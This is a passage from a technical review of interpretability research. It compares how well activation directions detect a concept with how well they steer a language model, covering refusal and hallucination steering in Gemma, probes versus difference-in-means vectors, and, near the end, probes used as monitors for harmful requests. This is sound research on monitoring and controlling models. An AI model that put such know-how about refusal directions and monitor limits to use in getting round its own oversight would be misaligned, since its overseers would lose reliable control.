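The model's activations nevertheless distinguish invented things from real ones. On 50 questions about each kind, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. Some of this separation may only reflect how unfamiliar the names are, since the length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, classifies 83% of the questions correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separates obscure real things from well-known ones (AUROC 0.993), but this doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as the explanation, because obscure names are unfamiliar too.

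They steered the model by adding a direction to its activations at layers 20 to 25, then counted refusals. They built one direction by difference-in-means from questions about invented and real things, and two more from the vectors that the model stores for output tokens. The "caution" direction is the average vector for openers such as "Unfortunately" and "There", minus the average for openers such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction is the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

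| Direction | AUROC for invented against real | Effect of steering Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 1.000 | Fewer refusals |
| Caution | about 1 | Made-up answers fall from about 70% to about 40% |
| Refusal | about 0.7 | Refusals rise from 12 to 16 out of 20 |

The difference-in-means result fits the paper's title, because a perfect detector pushed the model the wrong way. The caution direction doesn't fit the title, because it also detects almost perfectly but prevented many of the made-up answers, without causing any refusals on 50 real questions. On the 20 questions in the last row, it raised refusals from 12 to 17, one more than the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it did. Galeone and colleagues write that the refusal direction has more causal power, but these results don't support that.

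Both token-based directions also have an advantage in this test because they consist of the vectors for suitable first words. The model has only 26 layers, so steering at layers 20 to 25 acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. The difference-in-means direction has no such link to the output. The comparison therefore confounds whether a direction detects the concept with whether it comes from the output vocabulary.

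Galeone and colleagues then rotated the caution direction 15° toward the refusal direction and tested it on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora", with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. They present this as partly closing the gap between detection and control. But the rotated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, and they don't report how the unrotated direction performed on these questions, so the rotation may have contributed nothing.

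### The angle between the two directions

The paper's main measurement is the cosine between the caution and refusal directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It is 0.12 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Galeone and colleagues point out that two random directions in Gemma-2-2B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and they regard the small but consistent excess over this as a sign of the gap between detection and control.

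A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the stored vectors of all the listed tokens had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another, the dot product of the two directions would be (1 + 1 − 1)/20 = 0.05, their lengths would be √0.4 and √0.5, and the cosine would be 0.05 / √0.2, or about 0.11. Real token vectors aren't perpendicular, so this is a rough estimate, but it is close to the result for Gemma-2-2B. The lists were the same for every model, which would also help explain why the cosine varies so little between models and why instruction tuning barely changes it (0.1197 before, 0.1200 after).

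The cosine between the difference-in-means and refusal directions is −0.06, and shared words can't explain that value. It is still weak evidence about control. The difference-in-means and caution directions both detect almost perfectly, yet their cosine is only 0.11, so there is no single detecting direction. Galeone and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

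### Name copying and the double dissociation

They attribute the failure to a tendency to copy names that overwhelms the detection signal. When they applied the logit lens to the Norlandia question at layer 25, "Nor", the first piece of the name, had a probability of about 99%. Removing the detection component from the activation hardly changed this probability. The rest of the activation was typically about 12 times as large as the detection component.

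That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/48 of its length, so a component of roughly 1/12 is fairly large. The rest of the activation outweighs the detection component even more on real questions, so the imbalance is a general property of the model and not a sign of hallucination, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that made-up answers most often begin with "The" or "In", which is hard to reconcile with a 99% probability for "Nor" so close to the output. Copying may contribute, but the experiments don't establish it as the cause.

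Galeone and colleagues also claim a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. It describes finding one patient who has lost only the first of two abilities and another who has lost only the second, which suggests that the abilities are separate. In this case, Gemma-2-2B detects invented names but mostly answers anyway, whereas Llama-3.2-1B refuses every time, even though its caution and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular.

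Llama can still detect which names are invented. Its activations for invented and real names differ 12.5 times as much along the caution direction as along random directions. It also answers the real questions, so information about which names are real must reach its output somehow. The results show a single dissociation, detection without refusal. A double dissociation would also require a model that refuses correctly without detecting anything.

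There is limited evidence that this generalises. The clearest failure involves one direction, for one behaviour, in one model with two billion parameters. The steering tests on Llama and Qwen used only 15 invented and 15 real questions per model, and the rotated direction, which is mostly a detecting direction, changed the behaviour of both models. Gemma-2-9B was hard to steer, so its results include a cosine but no comparable test of control.

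Other behaviours have given different results. For the choice between plain JSON and JSON inside a code block, Galeone and colleagues found a single token-based direction that both detects the format and changes it on every query. They also cite earlier work in which researchers removed refusals by deleting the difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts from the activations. The hallucination study shows that a perfect detector can steer the wrong way, but not how often this happens.

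### Measures of separation

Researchers have to compare many behaviours to find out how often detection and steering go together. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) made such a comparison across several models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They found that how well steering works depends mostly on the behaviour's dataset and much less on the model. The dataset's activations might therefore predict how well steering will work before anyone tries it.

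Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this on six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, 26 about personality and attitudes, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. One question asks whether the model would say it's important to treat others with kindness, and "yes" counts as agreeable.

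Their steering vector μ is the difference-in-means between prompts that end in the matching answer and prompts that end in the opposite one. They add λμ to the activations and measure how far the model leans toward the matching answer:

m = (logit of the matching answer) − (logit of the opposite answer),

where a logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. Following Tan and colleagues, they define steerability as the slope of the average m against λ. If the average rises by 0.5 each time λ goes up by 1, steerability is 0.5.

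They compare this slope with four measures of the training activations. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋),

where V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with matching and with opposite answers. Mean alignment is the average cosine between μ and the differences for single question pairs. Manifold capacity is higher when two clouds of points stay separable after random projection to fewer dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences really occupy.

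Each combination of dataset and layer counts as one observation. These are the Pearson correlations with steerability:

| Measure | Range over six models | All models, layer controlled | All models, dataset controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

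Controlling for the layer matters most for predicting which behaviours can be steered, because it compares datasets without letting differences between layers inflate the correlation. With this control, the SNR has a correlation of 0.74 and accounts for about 55% of the variance. Controlling for the dataset instead compares a model's layers on the same behaviour. The SNR's rank correlation is then only 0.56, so it is a rougher guide to choosing a layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the SNR the best predictor, though mean alignment has a slightly higher rank correlation on all six models.

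Part of the correlation may come from how the slope is defined. Because μ isn't scaled to a standard length, a longer μ means a stronger push at the same λ. A longer μ also raises the SNR, which has ‖μ‖² in its numerator. Length can't explain all of the correlation, because mean alignment predicts steerability about as well and doesn't change when all the differences are scaled up together. How much length contributes is still unsettled, and dividing the slope by the length of μ would be an easy check.

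The outcome measure is also narrower than AxBench's, because it compares the scores of two answer tokens instead of judging a full answer. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that separation might improve steerability as they define it but harm fluency.

### A synthetic test

To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which the true direction is known:

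x = a v₀ + Σᵢ bᵢ vᵢ.

Here v₀ is the true direction of the target feature, the other vᵢ are background features that partly overlap with it and with each other, and only k of the bᵢ are nonzero. The average of a is higher by Δ in positive examples than in negative ones, and the bᵢ follow the same distribution in both. The 6,000 runs, of 400 pairs each, varied in the number of dimensions, the number of features, their overlap, k and Δ.

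In each run, the researchers computed μ and its cosine similarity π with the true direction v₀. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) had a rank correlation of 0.91 with π, but only −0.33 with k and almost none with the overlap between features. The researchers take this as support for the idea that separation predicts steerability because it reflects how well μ has recovered the true direction.

A correlation this high follows almost directly from averaging. Write V for V₊ + V₋ and n for the number of pairs. If the background is drawn independently for every example, it adds about V/n to the squared length of μ, so

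‖μ‖² ≈ Δ² + V/n and π² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + V/n).

Dividing the first expression by V gives SNR ≈ Δ²/V + 1/n, and therefore

π² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR).

With n fixed at 400, a higher SNR always gives a higher π. An SNR of 0.005 gives a π of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.01 gives about 0.87.

The only error in this simulation comes from using a finite sample of 400 pairs. With real activations, this error is usually small. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from different random samples of 200 or more examples had cosines above 0.99 with each other. The more serious problem with real data is a second property that always accompanies the concept, like San Francisco in the bridge texts. Such a property would raise the SNR while pulling μ away from the true direction. The simulation includes no such property, so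 it doesn't explain the correlation in real models. It also doesn't include steering, because there is no model whose output could change.

### Why one study found no relation

Braun and colleagues had already found that separation predicts steerability, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets. They measured it along the line between the two class averages:

d′ = (distance between the averages) / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

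where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the two classes along that line. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. The same was true of datasets whose individual differences pointed in similar directions.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, from personality traits to imitations of Marie Curie, and found almost no correlation between separation and steering (Pearson r = −0.045). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a correlation like Bhattarai and Alhanai's is very unlikely.

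However, Bas and Novak measured something different. They describe their separation measure in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, and neither version accounts for the spread of the examples. Two behaviours that each have class averages 4 apart would therefore get the same score, even if the standard deviation were 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The first would have a d′ of 4, and its classes would hardly overlap. The second would have a d′ of 1, and a detector for it would have an AUROC of only about 0.76, assuming normal distributions.

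Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested Llama-3.1-8B. On the personality datasets, ‖μ‖² alone has a Pearson correlation of −0.03 with steerability in that model. Dividing ‖μ‖² by the variance to get the SNR raises the correlation to 0.70.

This only partly reconciles the results, because the rank correlation of ‖μ‖² with steerability was still 0.49, while Bas and Novak's was −0.122. The outcome they measured probably explains some of the remaining difference. They used GPT-4.1's average score for how strongly the model's free-form answers showed the trait, not the increase over the unsteered model, so a trait that Llama already has would score high even if the vector had little effect. They also found that trait expression falls once steering becomes too strong. A long vector reaches that point at a smaller multiplier, so it could score low despite good separation.

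Bas and Novak propose that the kind of behaviour better predicts whether steering will work. Steering roughly matched prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but did far worse on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge about a person. The high personality scores could also reflect how the model behaves without steering.

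### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Even when a behaviour is steerable on average, steering works badly on many individual requests. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, it moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions, and this share varied from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation. Let r be the representation behind the model's ordinary answer to a request, and r_c one that leads to a fluent answer containing the concept. The ideal push for this request is the difference between them, which they write as a sum over concept directions:

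v_d = r_c − r = Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ.

An actual steering vector is an average over many examples and won't match v_d exactly. One part lies along v_d, the axis of the cylinder, and moves the model toward the desired answer. The rest is perpendicular to the axis and, depending on its angle around the axis, can strengthen either the target concept or competing ones. Gao and colleagues call the ranges of angles where it strengthens the target concept "sensitive sectors".

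They argue that one can calculate the size of the perpendicular part, but can't tell from v_d and the steering vector whether it will help. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. For example, if the concept directions in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (0.6, 0.8) could consist entirely of the third concept, or of 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second. The same push could help in one case and not in the other.

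They tested the hypothesis with 100 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Shrinking the perpendicular part of the steering vector made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths, but also kept the text coherent for longer, as they had predicted. They then compared pairs of requests for the same concept. If v_d determined the outcome, requests with similar v_d should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

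This null result fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if the strength at which a concept first shows up were measured noisily. The picture of the cylinder is weaker evidence because it comes from optimised vectors that all started as multiples of v_d, which made a dominant axis likely from the outset.

Gao and colleagues cite Bas and Novak's result as a sign that separation is an unreliable guide. But they also expect steerability to be irregular for single requests and measurable on average. This expectation is compatible with Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlations, which use averages over whole test sets.

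### Comparing concepts and comparing directions

The hallucination study and the studies of separation also make different comparisons. Bhattarai and Alhanai keep the method fixed and ask which behaviours it works for. Galeone and colleagues keep the behaviour fixed and ask which direction works. The answers can point in opposite directions, as these invented numbers show:

| Concept (invented scores) | DiffMean: AUROC | DiffMean: steering | Probe: AUROC | Probe: steering |
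|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.4 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Politeness | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

With either method, the concepts that are easier to detect are also easier to steer toward. Someone using DiffMean could therefore predict from AUROC that steering toward French will work better than steering toward politeness. But for every concept, the probe detects better than DiffMean and steers worse, so choosing the method with the higher AUROC would give worse steering each time.

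The real evidence fits this pattern, though no study covers both parts of it. The hallucination experiments compare directions for one behaviour, and two that were nearly perfect detectors had opposite effects on refusals. In AxBench, the probe matched DiffMean on detection but steered much worse. Braun and colleagues built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt and found that the vectors steered about equally well, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

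The SNR can't be used to choose between directions, because it has one value for each dataset and layer regardless of direction. A measure such as d′ does depend on the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer account of the work, illustrates a case where the two classes overlap heavily along the line between their averages but a linear classifier separates them well. Switching to the classifier's direction would raise the detection score but might not improve steering.

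Once detection is nearly perfect, AUROC is a poor predictor of steering even between concepts. With bell-shaped distributions, a d′ of 4 and a d′ of 8 both give an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. The perfect score in the hallucination study therefore doesn't show how far apart the invented and real names were, and DiffMean's average of 0.94 in AxBench leaves little room for differences between concepts. AxBench could be used to test directly how well separation predicts steering, because it has several directions for each of 500 concepts. The test would compute d′ and the steering score for every pair of concept and direction, then compare them between concepts and between directions for the same concept.

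## Why a good detecting direction can be a poor steering direction

The direction that scores best at detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering it. There are at least five possible reasons, and several may apply at once. They imply different results for interventions on a model, so such experiments can help distinguish them.

### A classifier cancels noise

Neuroscientists met this problem before language-model researchers did, because they train classifiers on brain recordings to infer what a person is doing. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in them. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only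 the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because the signal never reaches the second sensor.

A linear probe is a filter, and DiffMean is a pattern. To see how far apart they can be, let μ₁ be the average activation with the concept and μ₀ the average without it. Let Σ be the covariance matrix within each group, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off it. A detector w gives an average score that is higher by w · (μ₁ − μ₀) when the concept is present, and the variance of its scores within a group is w · Σw. The best detector makes the difference large relative to the spread, so it maximises

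(w · (μ₁ − μ₀))² / (w · Σw),

which is the square of d′ from the previous section. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(w · Σw) (μ₁ − μ₀) = (w · (μ₁ − μ₀)) Σw.

The two dot products are only numbers and don't affect the direction. Σw must therefore be parallel to μ₁ − μ₀, which means that

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

If all coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, Σ⁻¹ doesn't change the direction, and the best detector is DiffMean. Otherwise the two directions generally differ. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, also finds the direction of w if the data are unlimited and both groups have the same covariance.

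Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has two coordinates. References to the Golden Gate Bridge raise the first by 2 on average and leave the second alone, so the mean difference is (2, 0). Both coordinates also go up and down together, depending on how much a text sounds like a travel guide. Each has a variance of 10, and their covariance is 9. The inverse of Σ is then 1/19 times a matrix with 10 on the diagonal and −9 off it, so

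w ∝ (2 × 10, 2 × (−9)) ∝ (10, −9).

With bell-shaped distributions, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Direction | d′ | AUROC | Unit step: first coordinate | Unit step: second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, (1, 0) | 0.63 | 0.67 | +1 | 0 |
| Classifier, ∝ (10, −9) | 1.45 | 0.85 | +0.74 | −0.67 |

The classifier is a much better detector because it uses the second coordinate to subtract the travel-guide tone. Steering with the same vector turns that subtraction into a side effect. Almost half of the change lowers the second coordinate, even though references to the bridge don't lower it.

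Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data undoes the correction and gives the matching pattern. Here, Σ times (10, −9) is (19, 0), which points in the same direction as DiffMean.

If noise cancelling is the cause, classifiers should detect better than DiffMean, but their directions should be further from the change the concept produces. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found this in image networks. They added artificial features, such as a time stamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured the true direction by comparing each image's activations with and without the feature. In one network, DiffMean was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier was at every layer they tested, although the classifier separated the images better.

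Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to make them less sensitive to a misleading feature along a chosen direction. In one case, extra brightness had misled a network that estimates bone age from X-rays. Retraining with DiffMean raised its accuracy on brightened images from 0.46 to 0.61, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 0.79 to 0.74. None of the four classifiers tested raised accuracy on brightened images above 0.50. DiffMean did better in most of these tests, but in another network with the same task, a logistic classifier scored 0.74 and DiffMean scored 0.67.

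In AxBench, the probe steers worse than DiffMean, as predicted, but it detects about equally well rather than better, with almost the same AUROC. One possible reason is that 144 training texts are too few to estimate how thousands of coordinates vary together, so the probe's correction may add as much error as it removes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have separate vectors for detection (the encoder) and steering (the decoder). In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen cite Haufe and colleagues as a reason to treat the decoder vector, rather than the encoder vector, as a latent's representation of its concept. But AxBench already steers with decoder vectors, and most of its SAE latents steer poorly, so having a separate vector for steering evidently does not ensure good steering.

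### What the later layers respond to

A pattern shows how a concept changes the activations, but steering depends on how the activations change the output. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that control brain activity directly and observe the effect on behaviour. They say that interpreting such experiments requires a model of the behaviour, not of the brain recordings.

Suppose the later layers respond to the concept through a single dot product β · h. A push u changes this by β · u, so the best push of a given length is along β. If training has taught those layers to cancel noise as a good classifier does, β will resemble the classifier, and the classifier should steer better than DiffMean. The table shows the change in β · h for four possible values of β in the example above:

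| β | AUROC of β · h | Unit push along DiffMean | Unit push along the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9) | 0.85 | +1 | +1.35 |
| (1, 0) | 0.67 | +1 | +0.74 |
| (1, 1) | 0.59 | +1 | +0.07 |
| (1, 3) | 0.55 | +1 | −1.26 |

Researchers don't normally know β. In a blog post for the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose argues that DiffMean is then the safest choice because it has the best worst case. She assumes only that β · h, suitably scaled and shifted, predicts the concept labels better than a constant guess would. She proves that β must then have a positive dot product with μ₁ − μ₀, so a push along DiffMean always changes β · h in the right direction. A push in any other direction has a part perpendicular to DiffMean, and for some β that satisfies her assumption, that part is enough to reverse the effect, as in the last row of the table. A follow-up post from EleutherAI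 gives a similar result for erasing a concept from the activations.

The guarantee is weak. It covers the direction of the change but sets no minimum for its size, since β may respond only slightly to the concept. The worst case also includes readings barely better than chance, which a well-trained model may not use. The proof concerns one linear response, so it doesn't cover the push's other effects on the text. The guarantee explains why DiffMean is a sensible default, but not by how much it should beat a probe in a real model.

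Belrose's argument was partly meant to explain an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, whom AxBench cites for DiffMean. The experiment used simple true and false statements. To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that said Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the statement was true. They replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE toward TRUE. Replacing activations at the end of the statement had a large effect, so they looked for a truth direction there.

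They learned directions from statements about cities or the sizes of numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They added each direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. An effect of 0 means that the answer didn't change, and 1 means that the model judged a false statement true as confidently as it judged genuinely true ones, or the reverse. These are averages over four training sets and both kinds of change, calculated from the published results:

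| Direction | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| DiffMean | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The two directions classified the vocabulary statements about equally well, but DiffMean had three times the effect of the other direction in the smaller model. In the larger model, their effects were nearly equal. Noise cancelling could still explain both results if the larger model's truth direction overlaps less with other features, but the experiment doesn't test this.

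Differences in push length may also explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement raised the probe's score to that of the average true statement. The DiffMean push is then the full difference between the means, while a push along any other direction has that length multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the direction's angle to DiffMean. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier's push would have length 1.49 instead of 2 and would move the first coordinate by 1.1 instead of 2. At a wide angle, the push would be so short that the direction would seem to have almost no effect, even if a longer push along it worked.

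Marks and Tegmark report another result that can't come from noise cancelling, because it involves only DiffMean. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction learned from statements of the form "x is larger than y" had an average effect of 0.75. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to the training data made detection on the vocabulary statements more accurate but cut the effect to 0.40. They found this surprising and didn't explain it.

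### Many directions detect equally well

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks texts, so very different directions can have similar AUROCs. Suppose the average activations with and without a concept are 6 apart, and activations vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. DiffMean, which uses the difference between the averages as its direction, then has a d′ of 6 and an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. A direction 60° away from it has a d′ of 6 × cos 60° = 3, which still gives an AUROC of 0.98.

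A steering push along that second direction moves the activations along the mean difference by only half the push's length. The perpendicular part, 0.87 of the length, can point in any of thousands of directions unrelated to the concept. Two such detectors could have the same AUROC and a cosine of only 0.25, or even −0.5, with each other.

On this account, directions that detect a concept equally well should often differ in steering, as the probe and DiffMean do in AxBench. In a more extreme case, the hallucination study by Galeone and colleagues found two nearly perpendicular directions that both detected invented names almost perfectly but had opposite effects on refusals.

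A tie in detection doesn't explain why one direction steers better than another. If the difference in steering were due to chance, the probe should sometimes beat DiffMean, but it scores lower at all four combinations of model and layer in AxBench. One possible reason is that a unit push along DiffMean moves the activations further along the mean difference than a unit push in any other direction.

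Steering can also tolerate a large change of angle if the directions at both ends of the rotation affect the output. Galeone and colleagues rotated their caution direction toward the refusal direction in steps, up to 90°, and tested each version on 20 questions about invented things. The model refused 16 to 18 at every angle, compared with 12 without steering. With so few questions, the test could have missed moderate differences between angles.

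### Information can be readable but unused

A probe is trained to detect information in the activations, whether or not the later layers use it. If they don't, adding the probe's direction should have no specific effect at any strength, and removing it should leave the output unchanged.

For example, Galeone and colleagues found an SAE latent that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times didn't change how often Gemma-2-2B refused. The only effect was to spoil two correct answers about real things. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated invented from real names had no effect on behaviour. This result is weaker evidence, since the same information could have reached the output through other neurons.

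If the model doesn't use the information that a direction detects, changing activations along that direction should have no effect. This explanation fits the detecting component, whose removal hardly changed the next word. It fits the difference-in-means direction less well, because adding that direction reduced refusals. Having an unwanted effect is a separate failure from being unused.

Information can also remain readable at a token after the model has copied it elsewhere, as with the first letters of words in SAEBench. This may be one reason DiffMean steers worse from the later layers in AxBench even when it detects well there.

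Marks and Tegmark searched for activations that affect the model's answer and derived both the probe and DiffMean directions from them, so the directions' different effects in LLaMA-2-13B can't be due to location. The probe may still have relied on features at that location that later layers ignore. AxBench has no comparable check, because it uses the same layers for every concept.

Methods that train a direction on the model's output avoid much of this problem, because a direction that the later layers ignore can't reduce the training loss. The success of ReFT-r1 and later trained vectors is therefore evidence that probes often pick up information the model doesn't use, but only indirect evidence, because training on the output also adapts the vector in other ways.

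### Steering can push activations outside their usual range

Detection leaves activations unchanged, whereas steering produces activations that the later layers may never have received in training. The quantity √(s · Σ⁻¹s), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, measures how unusual a shift s is in standard deviations, accounting for correlations between coordinates.

In the two-dimensional example, DiffMean raises the first coordinate by 2 with the push (2, 0), which is 1.45 standard deviations. For the same increase, the classifier's direction requires the push (2, −1.8), which is 2.69 standard deviations. This push is about a third longer but nearly twice as unusual, because the two coordinates normally rise and fall together and it raises one while lowering the other. A direction that cancels noise well is therefore one along which activations vary little.

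The same property also affects steering strength, because AxBench scales each push by the direction's highest activation. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of about 3.2 along DiffMean and 1.0 along the classifier. If the highest activations differ in the same proportion, then at the same steering factor the push along the classifier is about a third as long as the push along DiffMean, and it moves the first coordinate only a quarter as far.

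If range matters, a stronger push should help at first and then damage the text. Wu and colleagues saw the concept score rise and then fall in this way at the earlier layer of each model. Galeone and colleagues found that pushing too hard made Gemma repeat "Paris" and made Llama-3.2-1B repeat "Tok", the first piece of "Tokyo". Qwen-2.5-1.5B didn't break down at any strength they tried, which they attribute to its larger activations. The factors that worked were 1 for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 15 for Gemma, so using the same factor for all three would have made the comparisons between them misleading.

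Adding a small vector can be enough to steer a model. Galeone and colleagues stopped Gemma-2-2B from putting JSON inside a code block by adding a vector only 0.6% as long as the activation. The vector had no effect when scaled by a factor below 2.5, and it worked on every query above 3.5. If a direction works only when the added vector is about as long as the activation, it may be a poor match for what the later layers respond to.

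The vectors trained with varying or learned strengths, described earlier, give the best evidence that strength matters, since similar vectors went from almost no effect to scores above 0.6. But neither those experiments nor the repeated words show that unusual activations are the cause, because raising the factor makes a push both longer and more unusual. Separating the two would require pushes that move the activations equally far along DiffMean but differ in how unusual they are.

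### Ranking texts is easier than writing them

Detection only requires ranking examples correctly, while a steered answer has to express the concept and also be relevant and fluent. Because the model generates each word based on the ones before it, an early mistake can affect the rest of the answer.

This explains how an AUROC of 0.94 is compatible with a steering score of 0.24. We would also expect good detectors to do better at steering if only the concept score counted. Jørgensen and Hansen's SAE latents fit this prediction, since they came close to prompting on the concept score and most of their shortfall was in relevance and fluency.

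Requiring steered answers to be good can't explain every gap between detection and steering, though. Marks and Tegmark measured only the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE, so their score didn't penalize bad writing, but the probe had much less effect than DiffMean in the smaller model. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 has a higher concept score than the other directions at any given level of relevance, so its lead doesn't come only from doing less damage to the answer.

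### What interventions have tested

A correlation between detection and steering scores can't distinguish between these five explanations, because all of them allow the two scores to diverge. Intervention experiments have tested parts of each explanation, but not always in language models or with pushes of equal length.

| Explanation | Evidence from interventions | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
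| Classifiers cancel noise | Marks and Tegmark pushed along both directions; Pahde and colleagues retrained image networks | That this is why the AxBench probe steers badly |
| Many directions detect equally well | Wu and colleagues and Galeone and colleagues steered with directions that tie on detection | Why DiffMean usually wins the tie |
| Readable information goes unused | Galeone and colleagues amplified and removed signals that detect invented names | How often probes for ordinary concepts rely on such information |
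| Pushes leave the usual range | Several studies varied the steering factor or trained vectors at matching strengths | That unusual activations do the damage, and not the size of the push |
| The scores demand different things | Marks and Tegmark found a gap without scoring the writing | How much of the gap in AxBench comes from relevance and fluency |

The best-supported claim is that directions with equal detection scores can have different causal effects, which several experiments show directly. The mathematics of noise cancelling is also certain, given its assumptions. We are less sure how much noise cancelling matters in a language model, where the covariance is hard to estimate and nobody knows exactly what the later layers respond to.

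AxBench's probe and DiffMean vectors would allow a more direct test. One could split each probe direction into a part along DiffMean and a part perpendicular to it, then steer the model with each part separately. If the perpendicular part does nothing, the probe is a diluted version of DiffMean, and a larger factor should correct its weak steering. If the perpendicular part removes other properties from the text, as the classifier in the example removes the travel-guide tone, noise cancelling is the likely cause. If it makes the text incoherent at a strength where DiffMean doesn't, that would support the explanation based on unusual activations.

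## What the scores support when someone claims control of a model

Someone who says an interpretability method gives control over a model may mean that the method can monitor for a behaviour, that it can change the behaviour, or that it has found the representation the model uses, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Closest benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
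| The method can monitor for a behaviour | Few misses and few false alarms on inputs unlike the training data, with a threshold fixed in advance | AxBench's AUROC and its F1 for rare concepts; SAEBench's sparse probing |
| The method can change the behaviour | A bigger effect than random directions of the same length, a comparison with prompting, and a check on what else changed | AxBench's steering score; RAVEL's Cause and Isolation |
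| The method has found the model's own representation | The signal predicts what the unsteered model does, and edits within its normal range change what the model does | None directly; RAVEL comes closest |

A monitor can work without using the model's own representation, and steering can succeed through something other than the concept on the label.

That makes the claim about the model's own representation the hardest to support, and with a real model there is no list of true features to check it against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. SAEs did much better at detecting the features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, so the result depends heavily on how researchers generate the activations.

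### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical monitoring task. They trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to recognise when a user was asking for help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

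The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. The test set included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training data, as well as harmless requests that contained alarming text, such as a request for synonyms of the text's key words.

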